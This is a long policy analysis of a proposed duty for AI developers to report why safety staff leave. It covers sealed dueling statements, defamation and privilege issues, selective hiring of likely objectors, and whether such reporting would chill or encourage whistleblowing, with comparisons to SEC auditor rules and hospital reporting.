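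An AI rule could work the same way. If the head of testing left, the developer would have to report whether, in the past year, she had told a manager that a test was unreliable, that a safeguard didn't work or that she would not approve a risk assessment. It wouldn't have to explain why she left. If it believed she left for a higher salary, it could say so, but it would still have to report the warning, even if it considered the salary more important.

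Cooley advises companies to write that an auditor "resigned", "was dismissed" or "declined to stand for reelection", and to avoid phrases such as "parted ways". Companies must also say so if there were no disagreements, so a company that hides one has to make a false statement rather than just leave it out. If the auditor refuses to write a letter, the SEC staff want the company to report the refusal.

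These are good rules, but they haven't made companies candid. Burks and Stevens found that the disputes companies disclosed when they fired auditors did not predict later corrections to the accounts. Auditors also have reason to leave quietly, since they need other companies to hire them, so a right to reply does little when neither they nor the company wants to say anything.

When someone does want to reply, the letter can be very specific. *Exhibit 17*, filed with an amended Form 8-K by ZIVO, is a letter from a director who was also an employee. The director claims to have been told of the termination by a named colleague, with another present, before anyone asked for a resignation, and to have learned only afterwards that the board had called it a dismissal for cause. This is one side's account, but an investigator could interview both colleagues and check the order of events.

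The writer also complains that after 36 business days the company had still not handed over the minutes of the relevant board meeting. An AI researcher would probably have the same problem as soon as she lost access to her work account. A right to reply is much less useful without the emails and meeting notes needed to write the reply. The developer should therefore have to preserve those records and let her consult those relevant to her departure, under supervision if they contain sensitive material.

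### Who files first

Under both securities rules, the company writes first and the departing party responds. This saves effort when they agree, but when they disagree, the company chooses what they argue about. If it writes that the head of testing mishandled documents, she has to use most of her reply to answer that charge, and her objection to the release comes last.

Letting her file first would prevent that. But the company would then see what she had disclosed and know what it could safely leave out. If she mentioned one cancelled test but not the other two, the company could explain the first and ignore the rest. She also might not know that the company was about to accuse her of something.

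Sealed statements would deal with both problems. Suppose she gives notice on Monday 1 March 2027. By Friday 5 March the developer tells the regulator her name, role and last working day, so an official can call her before any imminent release. By 15 March she and the developer each send the regulator a statement without seeing the other's. The regulator then shows each side the other's statement, and both have until 22 March to reply.

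Both sides would answer the same few factual questions:

- Did she raise a safety objection in the past year, and with whom?
- Was the company investigating her, and when did it start?
- Who first proposed that she should leave?
- Who chose her last day?

Suppose the hypothetical developer reports "no objection" for all 30 safety staff who left in a year, although six of them had objected. Five of the six file statements contradicting the developer, as do two other people who count a remark in a meeting as an objection. The official then has seven disputed cases to look into first. The official would find the sixth objector, who filed no statement, only by also calling people whose reports were undisputed.

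A departing employee should be free to file nothing. Her silence shouldn't delay the company's report or count as agreement with it, because she may be exhausted or looking for work. Eckstein and Granov would go much further with directors and executives, requiring each to sign the company's account or file a counter-disclosure and penalizing those who let a serious omission stand. That may suit a well-paid director with a duty to shareholders, but it would punish a junior researcher for failing to contradict a former employer with far better lawyers. Eckstein and Granov recognize that someone who has signed a false account would be afraid to correct it later, and they suggest rewards and lighter penalties for people who do.

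Sealed filing wouldn't stop the company from talking to the press in the meantime. A ban on public comment would probably face a First Amendment challenge in the United States, and it would also stop a company from answering false rumours. A more modest rule would require the company to include in its report any public statement it had made about the departure. If it told reporters that the head of testing had resigned and told the regulator that it had dismissed her, the regulator would have a record of the contradiction. The rule wouldn't catch anonymous briefings, since journalists protect their sources.

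### Accusations and dated records

A developer that accuses a departing employee of misconduct or poor work should have to supply its evidence, with dates. If she first objected to a release in February, a performance review from the previous November that describes missed deadlines is fairly convincing, but a critical review that her manager wrote in March, after four years of praise, is less convincing.

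A rule admitting only records that predate the objection would be too strict, because people can commit misconduct after they complain, and colleagues may take months to report something that happened earlier. An employee who heard that an investigation was coming could also make the evidence inadmissible by filing a safety objection before it began.

Timing alone is also weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks. Suppose 20 of the invented developer's 150 safety staff raise an objection each year, and 2% of all staff face an honest misconduct investigation in any year. About 0.4 objectors a year would then be investigated by coincidence. If the company also retaliates by investigating one objector in ten, that adds two investigations a year, and about one in six investigations of objectors would be honest. If it retaliates against only one in 50, half would be honest. Nobody knows which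 rate is closer to the truth at a real AI developer.

So the developer should be able to rely on later records but have to explain them. It would state when the conduct took place, when someone first reported it, who opened the investigation, and whether that person already knew about the safety objection. It would also say how it had treated other staff for similar conduct over, say, the past three years. In a case like Aschenbrenner's, that comparison could be the most revealing part. If OpenAI had only reminded five other people of its policy after they shared comparable documents with outsiders, it would need a better explanation for dismissing him. Its account would look much stronger if it had dismissed all five.

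Companies could respond by writing critical notes about everybody, so that a file always exists. This would have drawbacks for the company, since managers tend to dislike writing such notes and staff who see them may leave. A regulator could also compare the leaver's reviews with her pay, because it is hard to argue that someone was failing in a year when she received a large bonus.

If an allegation involves a third person, the details should go only to the regulator. The public report could state that the company had alleged misconduct, that the leaver disputed it, and whether the investigation began before or after her objection. Even that may be too much to publish about a named person whom no court or tribunal has judged. It would be safer to leave the allegation out of the public report, provided the company didn't repeat it to the press.

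### False statements and defamation

The SEC has rarely punished companies for a misleading account of a departure. In 2006 Thomas Perkins resigned from Hewlett-Packard's board because he objected to the board asking another director to leave after an investigation into leaks. The company reported no disagreement. The SEC ordered it not to break the rule again, but imposed no fine. In their guidance, SEC staff now use the case as an example of a disagreement that a company must report.

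Eckstein and Granov found few other cases. Universal Bioenergy lost its securities registration after failing to report its chief executive's resignation, but it had also failed to file five annual and 13 quarterly reports. This record would do little to deter a company from misreporting an awkward resignation. Eckstein and Granov want larger fines. They also want SEC examiners to interview departing directors and their colleagues about what happened and check their answers against the company's filing. Interviewing colleagues would be especially useful to an AI regulator when the person who left has accepted money to keep quiet.

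Officials can penalize a developer for a false statement only if they can show that it is false. "She left for personal reasons" is too vague to disprove, but an email could disprove "She raised no safety objection in the past twelve months." Because a developer controls its records, it should be liable for a wrong answer to a factual question even if it was merely careless. It should face a penalty for its opinion about why she left only if it knew the opinion was untrue. In the United States, knowingly giving a federal agency false information that matters to its work is already a crime, though prosecutors would probably have more urgent cases.

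The leaver and the company could also sue each other for defamation, a false statement that damages someone's reputation. A researcher could sue over a claim that she leaked secrets, and a developer could sue over a claim that it hid test results. Fear of a lawsuit is one honest reason for writing "personal reasons". If an exit-disclosure duty demanded more detail without protection from such lawsuits, developers would have a legal excuse for being vague.

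US law protects required reports to different degrees. New York's highest court ruled in *Rosenberg v. MetLife* (2007) that a broker can't sue his former firm for defamation over what it writes about his departure on the official form, even if the firm acted out of spite. This encourages firms to write freely but leaves brokers with little defence against a malicious account. The 1986 Act on hospitals gives narrower protection. Someone who files a report with the data bank is liable, but only if they knew the information was false.

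The hospital rule looks like the better model, and it should protect both sides. Eckstein and Granov point to defamation suits as a company's remedy against directors who resign in bad faith. But a developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars can ruin a researcher with a lawsuit it loses, because her legal costs could exceed her savings. The hospital standard would protect her if she honestly believed what she told the regulator, even if she was wrong. A court should be able to dismiss a hopeless claim early and make the developer pay her costs. The protection should also continue if the regulator publishes her statement. Ordinary defamation law would still apply to anything she posts online separately and to the company's remarks to the press.

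### Legal advice and trade secrets

Developers often ask lawyers to run misconduct investigations. The lawyers' notes and advice are usually confidential under attorney-client privilege, which lets a client keep its communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. A developer could tell the regulator that an investigation had found serious misconduct, then cite the privilege to avoid showing how the investigators reached that conclusion.

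The law can prevent this without abolishing the privilege. A developer that wants to rely on a finding in its report should have to supply the underlying facts, such as the document the employee allegedly leaked, the date and the names of witnesses. Those facts generally aren't privileged just because a lawyer collected them. A developer that prefers to keep everything confidential should leave the finding out.

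The departing employee may know privileged information too. Suppose a company lawyer warned the head of testing, who later left, that the release might break SB 53. The privilege belongs to the company, so she can't waive it. She can still describe what she saw, including the test results, the date of the meeting and the decision to go ahead. In her statement, she could also say that the company had received legal advice, without giving its content, and the regulator could ask the company about it. Few researchers could reliably tell what they may disclose, so she would need her own lawyer, and the duty might require the developer to pay for a few hours of independent advice.

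Trade secrets are likely to cause more arguments, because a useful statement might mention what an unreleased model can do, how the company tests it or how much computing power went into its training. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. A researcher who thinks a release was reckless but legal may not be covered. An exit-disclosure law should therefore protect her if she reveals a trade secret in her confidential statement to help explain her departure.

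If the statements are public, someone has to remove the secrets first. The developer could propose cuts within five business days, but an official should make the final decision, because a company editing its critic's statement may claim that too much is secret. For example, a departing employee might write, "On 3 February I told my manager that we had cut the biological-risk tests from six weeks to two." The developer might argue that the length of its tests is confidential. The official could remove the two durations and leave the rest, so that readers still learned that she had objected to shorter tests. Some details should stay out of the public version even if the company doesn't object to publishing them, such as a method that got the model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

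## Hiring fewer people who might object

A developer that hired no one likely to leave in protest would have no contested departures to relabel, delay or explain. It could turn down candidates who have publicly criticised AI companies, or favour people who seem unlikely to object. This would usually be lawful, because employers can reject candidates for almost any reason.

### What a likely objector costs

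If a reported safety objection costs the company C, a candidate with a 10% chance of leaving over safety in a given year costs it an average of 0.08 × C more per year than an equally able candidate with a 2% chance.

In the earlier example, an objection cost the company $2 million if the report was public and $500,000 if only the regulator saw it. The difference in expected cost between the two candidates is $160,000 or $40,000 a year. If the job pays $1 million a year, hiring the candidate more likely to object is like paying 16% or 4% more for the same work. These figures are illustrative, and nobody knows what C would be for a real developer. A company would probably ignore $40,000 if the riskier candidate were clearly better at the job, but $160,000 could settle a close decision.

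Blocking other forms of evasion makes selective hiring more attractive. If the developer can buy an objector's silence for $300,000, an objection need not cost it more than that, and the difference in cost between the candidates is at most $24,000 a year. Banning such deals raises that difference to $160,000 a year if reports are public.

A cause-neutral trigger reduces the difference, because a report no longer marks someone as an objector. The invented developer files 30 reports a year, six of them about objectors. If outsiders know the proportion but can't tell which six, they might give each report a fifth of the weight of a known objection, so each would cost the company $400,000. The candidate more likely to object is still eight percentage points more likely to leave, which adds $32,000 a year to her expected cost. A candidate who is eight points more likely to leave for a better offer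 adds the same amount, so the developer has less reason to single out critics.

The difference grows again if readers can identify protest exits, for instance because someone resigns the day after a release. If readers could identify half of these exits, the difference would be about $89,000. Leavers' statements and calls from the regulator are meant to identify objectors, so they could increase it too. Confidentiality helps because it lets the regulator learn who objected without the publicity that makes up most of C.

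### What a recruiter can see

Recruiters can look up a candidate's public criticism, signed letters and earlier resignations, and ask former colleagues what she was like to work with. But these checks won't show how she would react to a release that nobody has planned yet, or whether she could afford to give up her shares. Someone with no public record of dissent may never have had a reason to object.

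Suppose 25 of 100 candidates have a 10% yearly chance of leaving over safety and the other 75 have a 2% chance. The average is 4%, the same as for the invented developer's safety staff. Ten people in each group have signed a letter criticising AI companies. The 20 signers have an average chance of 6%, and the other 80 have an average of 3.5%. If C is $2 million, choosing a non-signer over a signer saves the company an expected $50,000 a year, much less than the $160,000 it would save by choosing someone from the 2% group over someone from the 10% group. If it rejects all 20 signers, it turns away 10 people from the 2% group, and 15 people from the 10% group remain among the other 80 candidates.

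A recruiter would probably learn even less from a real letter. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. More than 1,200 people had signed by the day after its publication in July, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). OpenAI and Anthropic issued supportive statements, while Meta declined to comment (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

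Anthropic would have little reason to reject applicants for signing the letter, since its own chief executive agrees with them. This suggests that staff at some developers can worry publicly about the speed of AI progress without harming their careers. But the letter is poor evidence that those developers tolerate dissent, because the signers didn't ask any company to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi praised the wording for letting people sign without endorsing a particular view of the risks.

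The signers' published comments show that their views differ, but a recruiter who read only the list of names would treat them all as the same risk. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. Joshua Achiam, whose mission alignment team OpenAI had broken up earlier in the year, hoped that the resulting rules wouldn't be excessive.

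Signing a letter that opposes one's own employer is stronger evidence of willingness to object. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to refuse the Pentagon's demands to use AI models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing people without human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic*. But signing alongside hundreds of colleagues is much easier than resigning.

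None of these accounts describes how recruiters treated the signers. The idea that AI developers would screen out likely objectors is an inference from their incentives, and the best available evidence comes from other employers.

### When dismissals became riskier for employers

For most of the twentieth century, US employers could generally dismiss people for any reason or none. In the 1970s and 1980s, most state courts began to recognise exceptions. Under the implied-contract exception, a dismissed worker could sue if the employer had implicitly promised not to fire anyone without good cause, for instance in a staff handbook. The public-policy exception protected workers from dismissals that would undermine an important public policy, such as being fired for reporting wrongdoing or serving on a jury.

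States adopted these exceptions at different times. Autor, Donohue and Schwab (2006), in *The Costs of Wrongful-Discharge Laws*, used this to estimate the effect on employment, with data from a monthly survey of about 100,000 adults between 1978 and 1999. For each adoption, they measured the change in employment from the two years before it to the second and third years after it, and compared this with the change in states that had adopted no exception in that period. The implied-contract exception reduced the share of people in work by 0.8% to 1.7%. The effect disappeared after six or seven years, perhaps because employers found ways around the law or realised it would cost them little.

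The public-policy exception is closer to an exit-disclosure duty, because it covers whistleblowers. It had no robust effect on employment, but that is only limited evidence that a disclosure duty would not reduce hiring. With controls for regional trends, the estimate is a fall of 0.07% with a standard error of 0.59 percentage points, so a fall of just over 1% would also fit the data. Successful lawsuits under this exception were also rare, because courts usually required a clear breach of a statute. Employers had more to fear from the implied-contract exception, which was vaguer and could cover their whole workforce.

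In the longer term, the implied-contract exception reduced employment most among older and better-educated people, who were the most likely to sue. Employers may have avoided hiring them for that reason, although the study measured employment and not whom employers rejected. Autor and colleagues also cite several studies which found that the Americans with Disabilities Act, a 1990 law against discrimination, reduced the employment of disabled people. Employers can often see a disability before they hire someone, as they could see that an applicant had signed a letter. But the Act also makes employers pay for adjustments at work, so fear of lawsuits over dismissals may not explain the fall in employment.

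An employer can avoid lawsuits over dismissal by not dismissing anyone, but it can't stop people from resigning. An exit-disclosure duty might therefore give it a stronger reason than dismissal law does to be careful about whom it hires. The employer could also give its staff fewer reasons to resign, by running the tests they ask for or delaying a release, which supporters of the duty would presumably welcome.

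Employers also used more temporary workers. In *Outsourcing at Will*, Autor (2003) compared states from 1979 to 1995 and found that the implied-contract exception increased employment through temporary-help agencies by about 22%, or 14% on his lower estimate. That explains up to a fifth of the industry's growth between 1973 and 1995. An agency worker could seldom claim that anyone had promised her a lasting job, so a company could end her assignment with little legal risk. Autor found no consistent increase in other business services, such as advertising and cleaning, where the exception gave companies no similar reason to outsource. This makes it less likely that companies in the adopting states were simply more inclined to outsource.

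Companies gained no such advantage from agency workers under the public-policy exception, because a worker dismissed for whistleblowing could sue whether a company or an agency employed her. Likewise, if the duty covers contractors, a developer would gain nothing by filling a safety post with a contractor who might object. Companies also lose knowledge when they use temporary staff. Autor quotes a manager who let temporary workers take orders but would never have one handle a dissatisfied customer. A developer could hand routine tests to people on short contracts, but would find it harder to replace someone who knows its models well.

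### What happens to people who dissent

A record of dissent could put off future employers or attract those who want independent-minded people. Two studies of Chinese company directors reach opposite conclusions about which happens.

China requires independent directors of listed companies to publish their opinions on important board decisions, so outsiders can see who objected. Du, Hou and colleagues (2018), in *Does independent directors' monitoring affect reputation?*, started with 23,805 opinions published from January 2005 onwards. Directors who objected were more likely to leave that company's board and tended to lose board seats overall. Yet share prices rose at other companies where they were directors, so investors seemed to value them. Du and colleagues suggest that controlling shareholders, who often choose the directors, prefer people who won't scrutinise them closely.

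Jiang, Wan and Zhao studied directors' votes in China from 2004 to 2012 and found that dissent eventually led to more outside directorships. They compared directors voting on the same board, so differences between companies are less likely to explain the result. This finding and that of Du and colleagues could both be right if dissenters lose seats at first and gain others later. Du and colleagues acknowledge that some directors may also have left troubled companies by choice. The two studies leave it unclear whether dissent harms a director's career in the long run.

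Some AI researchers have quickly found new jobs after publicly criticising their employers. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, criticised the company's priorities when he resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic the same month. He was one of the best-known people in his field, and less prominent critics may find it harder to get hired. A company also has more reason to hire someone who objected to a competitor's conduct than someone who seems likely to object to its own.

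### Reasons to hire critics anyway

Few people can do advanced safety research, so a developer that rejects some of them over a signature may have to leave posts empty or hire less able people. The size of OpenAI's stock awards suggests that companies compete hard for AI staff. When good candidates are this expensive, saving $50,000 by reducing the risk of an objection is unlikely to change many hiring decisions.

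Rejecting critics could also hurt a developer's reputation. Researchers who care about safety talk to one another, and some would avoid a company known for turning critics away. This pressure is probably strongest on developers that advertise their concern for safety.

The best reason to hire critics is that a safety team needs them. Someone who looks hard for faults in a model is likely to find some, and may resign if nobody fixes them. Suppose a faulty release would cost the company $100 million in lawsuits and lost business. The candidate who is more likely to object costs an extra $160,000 a year, so she would be worth hiring if she reduced the yearly chance of such a release by more than 0.16 percentage points.

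Hiring managers could avoid critics even when hiring them would be good for the company. If a team member resigns in protest, the manager has to explain it within days, but if that person prevents a disaster, nobody may ever know how bad it would have been.

Some caution in hiring is also reasonable. A developer may prefer someone who raises problems, argues for a solution and stays over someone who leaves at the first disagreement. Only the second person would trigger an exit report. Selective hiring would do little harm if it favored people who object and stay, but recruiters can't easily tell them apart from people who never object.

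### Protecting applicants

A law could forbid developers from rejecting applicants for having lawfully raised a safety concern or given a regulator a statement about an earlier job. Since 2018, Britain has similarly barred National Health Service employers from discriminating against applicants who appear to have blown the whistle. Under the proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, someone who objected at one developer and then applied to another would be neither a current nor a former worker at the second company, so a drafter would need to mention applicants explicitly.

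Such a rule would be hard to enforce, because most applicants for a sought-after job get rejected and few learn why. Statistics would help only a little. Suppose the invented developer interviews 60 finalists a year for 30 safety posts, and 12 of the 60 have criticised AI companies in public. If each finalist has an even chance of an offer, about six of the 12 critics should get one. If only three did, that would look suspicious, but chance alone would produce three or fewer about 7% of the time, so the regulator would need several years of data to be confident of bias. Even then, the company could avoid the comparison by rejecting critics before the final round.

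The comparison would also raise a privacy problem, because somebody would have to keep a list of applicants who had criticised AI companies. Many of those applicants would not want such a list to exist.

The rule would still be worth having because it would protect hiring staff who report violations. A recruiter whose manager tells her to avoid people who signed a certain letter may have no protection if she reports the instruction, since screening out critics is generally lawful and SB 53's special protection probably doesn't cover recruiters. If a California statute made such screening unlawful, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code would protect her. Companies would then hesitate to write such an instruction down or give it to many people.

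### Headcount and turnover

A regulator could also publish the number of safety staff at each developer and the share who leave each year. Both figures would come from the register of covered staff, so producing them would take almost no extra work.

Figures for safety staff and total staff would show if a developer was hiring fewer safety staff altogether. If a developer grew from 3,000 to 4,500 people while its safety staff stayed at 150, their share would fall from 5% to about 3.3%, and the regulator could ask why. There could be a good reason, such as a new sales office, but a developer that had stopped filling safety posts would find that harder to hide.

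The same figures contain almost no information about which people a developer hires. The invented developer's six yearly exits over safety could come from 38 staff with a 10% chance of leaving for that reason each year and 112 with a 2% chance. The 38 also leave for other reasons, at the same 16% a year as everyone else. If the developer replaced everyone who left with people from the 2% group, only about eight of the 38 would remain after five years, even if it dismissed no one.

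By then, the safety team would still have 150 people, but exits over safety would have fallen from six a year to about four, and total exits from 30 to about 28. Nobody would notice the change, because ordinary chance can move the yearly total by five or so in either direction. These figures assume that the developer can identify likely objectors perfectly. A developer with only public records to go on would identify fewer of them, so the change would be smaller and even harder to see.

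Selective hiring is the hardest response to detect because a developer that fixed the problems its staff complained about would also have fewer protest exits and lower turnover. Renaming a job leaves a gap in the register, and a severance deal leaves a contract and a payment, but a developer that hires selectively files every report accurately and on time. The hiring manager may not even think of the choice as avoiding critics if he wrote on the interview form that another candidate would fit in better.

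Publishing turnover could make the problem worse. If customers and journalists treat a high figure as a sign of trouble, a developer has another reason to prefer people who will stay whatever happens. A safer rule would have developers publish the headcount and the safety team's share of all staff, but report turnover only to the regulator. The regulator could then ask a developer with unusually few departures how it chooses its safety staff, and interview some recent hires and some candidates it recently rejected.

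## Silence among staff and leavers

An exit-disclosure duty may make staff less willing to speak, even if the developer does nothing to evade it. A researcher who knows that a safety objection could end up in a government file might decide not to raise one. The regulator would then see fewer objections and could wrongly conclude that safety had improved.

### How people could go quiet

Some researchers might avoid safety roles because a filing would follow them when they left. How many depends on who can read the filing. Hospitals can see a doctor's data bank report for the rest of their career, but a filing that no employer can see would worry researchers much less. If people were avoiding safety work, the developer would get fewer applicants for safety posts than for other research posts at the same pay, and more of its safety staff would ask to move. At the invented developer, 15 of the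 150 safety staff move to other work each year, so a rise to 30 soon after the duty began would be worth asking about.

Staff who stay in safety work might stop putting concerns in writing. If the exit report must list every objection the leaver raised in the past year, the company may have to disclose an email saying that a test was too short. The sender's manager may ask her to phone next time. Suppose staff logged 40 written concerns in the year before the duty began and 20 in the year after. If outside testers found as many faults in the company's models as before, staff probably noticed as many problems but wrote fewer down. If the testers found half as many faults, the models may have improved.

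Managers have their own reasons to keep fewer records. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) points out that an outside review of an AI company's safety policies can create legal risk. If the review reveals that the company knew of a potential harm and didn't respond, it may help prove negligence in a later lawsuit. An exit-disclosure duty would give another outsider a reason to ask for such evidence. A cautious manager could stop taking minutes at release meetings, or set messages to auto-delete after a week. An inspector can check when someone changed the deletion settings, but missing minutes are harder to interpret because many managers dislike writing them anyway.

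People who leave might give a bland reason, as company directors often do when they resign, to protect friendships and future jobs. A regulator could test for this by calling a sample of leavers a year later, when they have settled into new jobs, and comparing their answers with the reasons they wrote when they left.

Others might stay in their jobs to avoid a filing, which is nearly impossible to observe because the only sign is that they don't resign. Staff on work visas may be especially cautious. Gitau and colleagues point out that the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act doesn't mention retaliation through an employee's immigration status, which leaves a powerful deterrent in place.

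### Surveys of AI company staff

Some AI company staff are already afraid to speak up, but the published evidence doesn't establish how many. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an anonymous survey in which AI employees said they didn't know of reporting channels or feared retaliation if they used them. One expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had thought going to the government would break a confidentiality agreement. The account of the survey gives no sample size or method.

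AIWI and Coventry University are running a more careful survey, which asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about reporting channels and barriers to speaking up. To filter out impostors, it includes questions that only insiders should be able to answer. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet. The results will come from volunteers, who may be angrier or braver than their colleagues. Because every question is optional, the most frightened respondents may also skip the most important ones.

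Surveys of other workplaces give a rough idea of how common silence is. In a survey of 2,400 executives and employees, three in ten employees did not feel safe reporting harmful or unethical AI behaviour internally, but 90% of the executives thought that staff were comfortable raising concerns, according to HRreview's *Employees ‘stay silent’ over harmful AI errors at work*. A survey by the law firm Outten & Golden found that one in three employees would not report misconduct for fear of retaliation, according to Corporate Compliance Insights (2026). AI researchers can find new jobs more easily than most of the people surveyed, though they often have more shares to lose.

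The fear of speaking up has some basis. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) examined whistleblowers in several industries and found that speaking up harmed the careers of 43% to 57% of them. Only 13% reported anonymously. But the study could include only people who spoke up, so it missed anyone who kept quiet for lack of a safe channel. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that people care little about anonymity.

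In November 2025 OpenAI had a public whistleblowing policy and Anthropic didn't, although Anthropic described its internal channels and planned to publish more, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). Staff may not trust a policy even if it is published. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company against a complaint. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, The Information reports.

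Some staff speak publicly. By September, more than 1,300 had signed the July letter on pacing AI development, according to Fortune (2026). But on riskier subjects, people seem to prefer to stay anonymous. AIWI found that over twelve months, anonymous disclosures to journalists far outnumbered public ones. In 2024, staff at several AI companies privately shared concerns with Gladstone AI, a firm that was writing a report on AI risks and named neither them nor their employers, TIME reported. Many people who won't sign a public statement might therefore fill in a confidential one.

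### Peer review and Doe v. Rodgers

Critics of the hospital rule predicted that it would discourage doctors from reviewing one another's work. The data bank's guidebook broadened the meaning of "investigation" to include reviews that a hospital starts because of a specific concern about a doctor. Libby Snelson, a lawyer for hospital medical staffs, said this was "going to have a chilling effect", according to Credentialing Resource Center's *NPDB*. She argued that good peer review can fix a problem before the hospital has to restrict anyone. If merely starting a review makes a resignation reportable, doctors may be slower to start one.

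Snelson's warning is plausible, but it was a prediction, made within weeks of the new guidebook's release. The survey of rural hospitals described earlier comes closest to testing it, and a fifth of the hospitals admitted making more use of measures that avoid a report. But the survey covered discipline and training, and a hospital can switch to lighter penalties while its doctors criticise one another as freely as before.

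In *Doe v. Rodgers*, a surgeon says he resigned because he didn't know the hospital would report it. This account comes from his lawyer's *Petition for Writ of Certiorari* (Thomashower, 2023), so these are one side's allegations. In October 2009, a complication arose during an appendix operation at a New York hospital. The surgeon wanted to leave for a fellowship, but he asked the chief medical officer whether he was under investigation and said he would stay and defend himself if he was. The officer said no, despite having attended a meeting about the investigation that day. The surgeon resigned, and the hospital reported him for resigning while under investigation.

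He learned of the report seven months later, when another hospital turned him down because of it. He asked the federal health department to review it, but the department replied that it could not consider whether an investigation had been warranted or whether the hospital had treated him fairly, and it kept the report on file. State health officials had found nothing wrong with the operation, according to the petition, yet scores of hospitals rejected him.

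He sued in 2012 and lost in the trial court. The D.C. Circuit upheld that result in *John Doe v. Judith Rodgers* (2023), and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Rebuffs Surgeon’s Challenge to Reporting Scheme* (2023) reported. The refusal left the reporting rule in place but didn't endorse the lower courts' reasoning.

If his account is right, fear of a report would have kept him in his job. An AI researcher would have less reason to fear a report if departures were reported whatever their cause, unless the report also included a misconduct allegation that future employers could read.

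### Why acting on every accusation can silence people

If a regulator investigated every time a leaver made an accusation, and only then, the company could work out who had accused it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel model this problem for reports that nobody can verify in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), and published a later version as *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019).

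In the model, the regulator first commits to investigating a certain share of reports that accuse a manager of wrongdoing and a certain share of those that don't. The manager then decides whether to do something wrong, and can threaten to punish an employee if an investigation follows. The employee sees what he did and sends her report. He can't read it, but he finds out whether the regulator investigates.

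In one of the paper's numerical examples, the manager gains 5 from wrongdoing and loses 10 from an investigation. He also loses 20 for each unit of harm he inflicts on the employee, because retaliation is risky and unpleasant. The employee gains 4 if she truthfully accuses him and the regulator investigates, and 1 if she keeps quiet and the regulator investigates anyway.

Suppose the regulator investigates every accusation and nothing else. The manager threatens her with a loss of slightly more than 4 if there is an investigation, so she keeps quiet. No investigation follows, so he never has to carry out the threat and keeps the full 5.

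Now suppose the regulator investigates 50% of accusations and 5.2% of reports that contain no accusation. To silence her, he must threaten harm of about 4.3. If he is investigated anyway, he has to carry out the threat, and he loses about 87 by doing so, plus 10 from the investigation. A 5.2% chance of losing 97 is an average loss of about 5, which cancels his gain from wrongdoing. If he lets her report him instead, he has a 50% chance of losing 10, which is also an average loss of 5, so he no longer gains from wrongdoing either way.

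Most of the employee's protection comes from occasionally investigating even when her report is clean. The manager then can't be sure that she said anything, and threatening her becomes less worthwhile for him. If only half of the accusations are investigated, investigations of clean reports can stay rare and still hide whether an accusation prompted any particular investigation.

The company therefore shouldn't be able to infer what a leaver wrote in her statement from what the regulator does next. An official can easily disguise phone calls by calling all 30 people who leave the invented developer's safety staff in a year. Requests for test records are more revealing. If the regulator asks for records only after the six departures over a safety objection, every request identifies an objector. If it also asks after four of the other 24 departures, chosen at random, only six of the ten requests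 follow a safety objection.

Requesting records after three of the six objections and two of the other 24 departures would give the same cover with half as many requests. But three objections would then get no follow-up, and one of them could concern a model that is about to be released. The extra requests seem worth making when a missed warning could be catastrophic.

Under the model, random requests can't protect a leaver if the regulator shows the company everything she wrote in her sealed statement. She should therefore be able to mark part of it for the regulator only. An official could treat that part as a lead and ask for records but, in fairness to the company, shouldn't publish it or penalise the company based on it without letting the company answer.

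Stronger protection for people who complain also protects those who make false accusations out of spite. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that with enough such people, a drop in complaints no longer proves a drop in wrongdoing. Investigations also take up staff time at companies that have done nothing wrong.

In the model, a manager carries out his threats, perhaps to protect his reputation. Real managers may bluff. A leaver is also harder to punish than an employee, though a former manager can still give her a poor reference.

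Silence by itself reveals very little, because in the model any number of complaints under a single fixed policy is compatible with any amount of wrongdoing. A regulator can learn more by raising both investigation rates in the same proportion. Employees then have as much cover as before, so a change in complaints suggests a change in the company's conduct. But with only a handful of AI developers and about 30 reports a year from each, it could take years to tell a real change from chance.

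### How a routine filing could make speaking easier

At present, a leaver who wants to warn a regulator has to find the right office, decide whether her worry is serious enough and make the first call. Under an exit-disclosure duty, an official would ask every leaver the same questions, so she would not need to know which reporting channels exist. Answering "yes" to "Did you raise a safety objection in the past year?" feels less like betrayal than volunteering the information. Being asked would also help people whose doubts fall short of an accusation, such as a tester who thinks two more weeks of work might have changed the result.

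A filing could also protect the leaver. If the company later claims that she never raised a concern, she can point to a dated statement that she did. Gitau and colleagues want the AI Whistleblower Protection Act to presume retaliation when an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected disclosure, unless the employer can show otherwise. If her statement counted as protected, the 90 days would run from its date. A company that shut her out of a share sale six weeks later would then have to show that it wasn't retaliating.

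Neither these benefits nor the feared chilling effect has been tested at AI developers. In the hospital system, reports go to the people who decide whether to hire the doctor, which suggests that a lot depends on who reads them. A confidential report on every leaver would remove most of the harm to leavers' job prospects. It would do less for current staff, whose managers may react badly to a written objection long before anyone resigns. On balance, the duty seems more likely to help leavers speak than to silence them, but it could either increase or reduce written concerns inside the company.

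### Forms, corrections and preserved records

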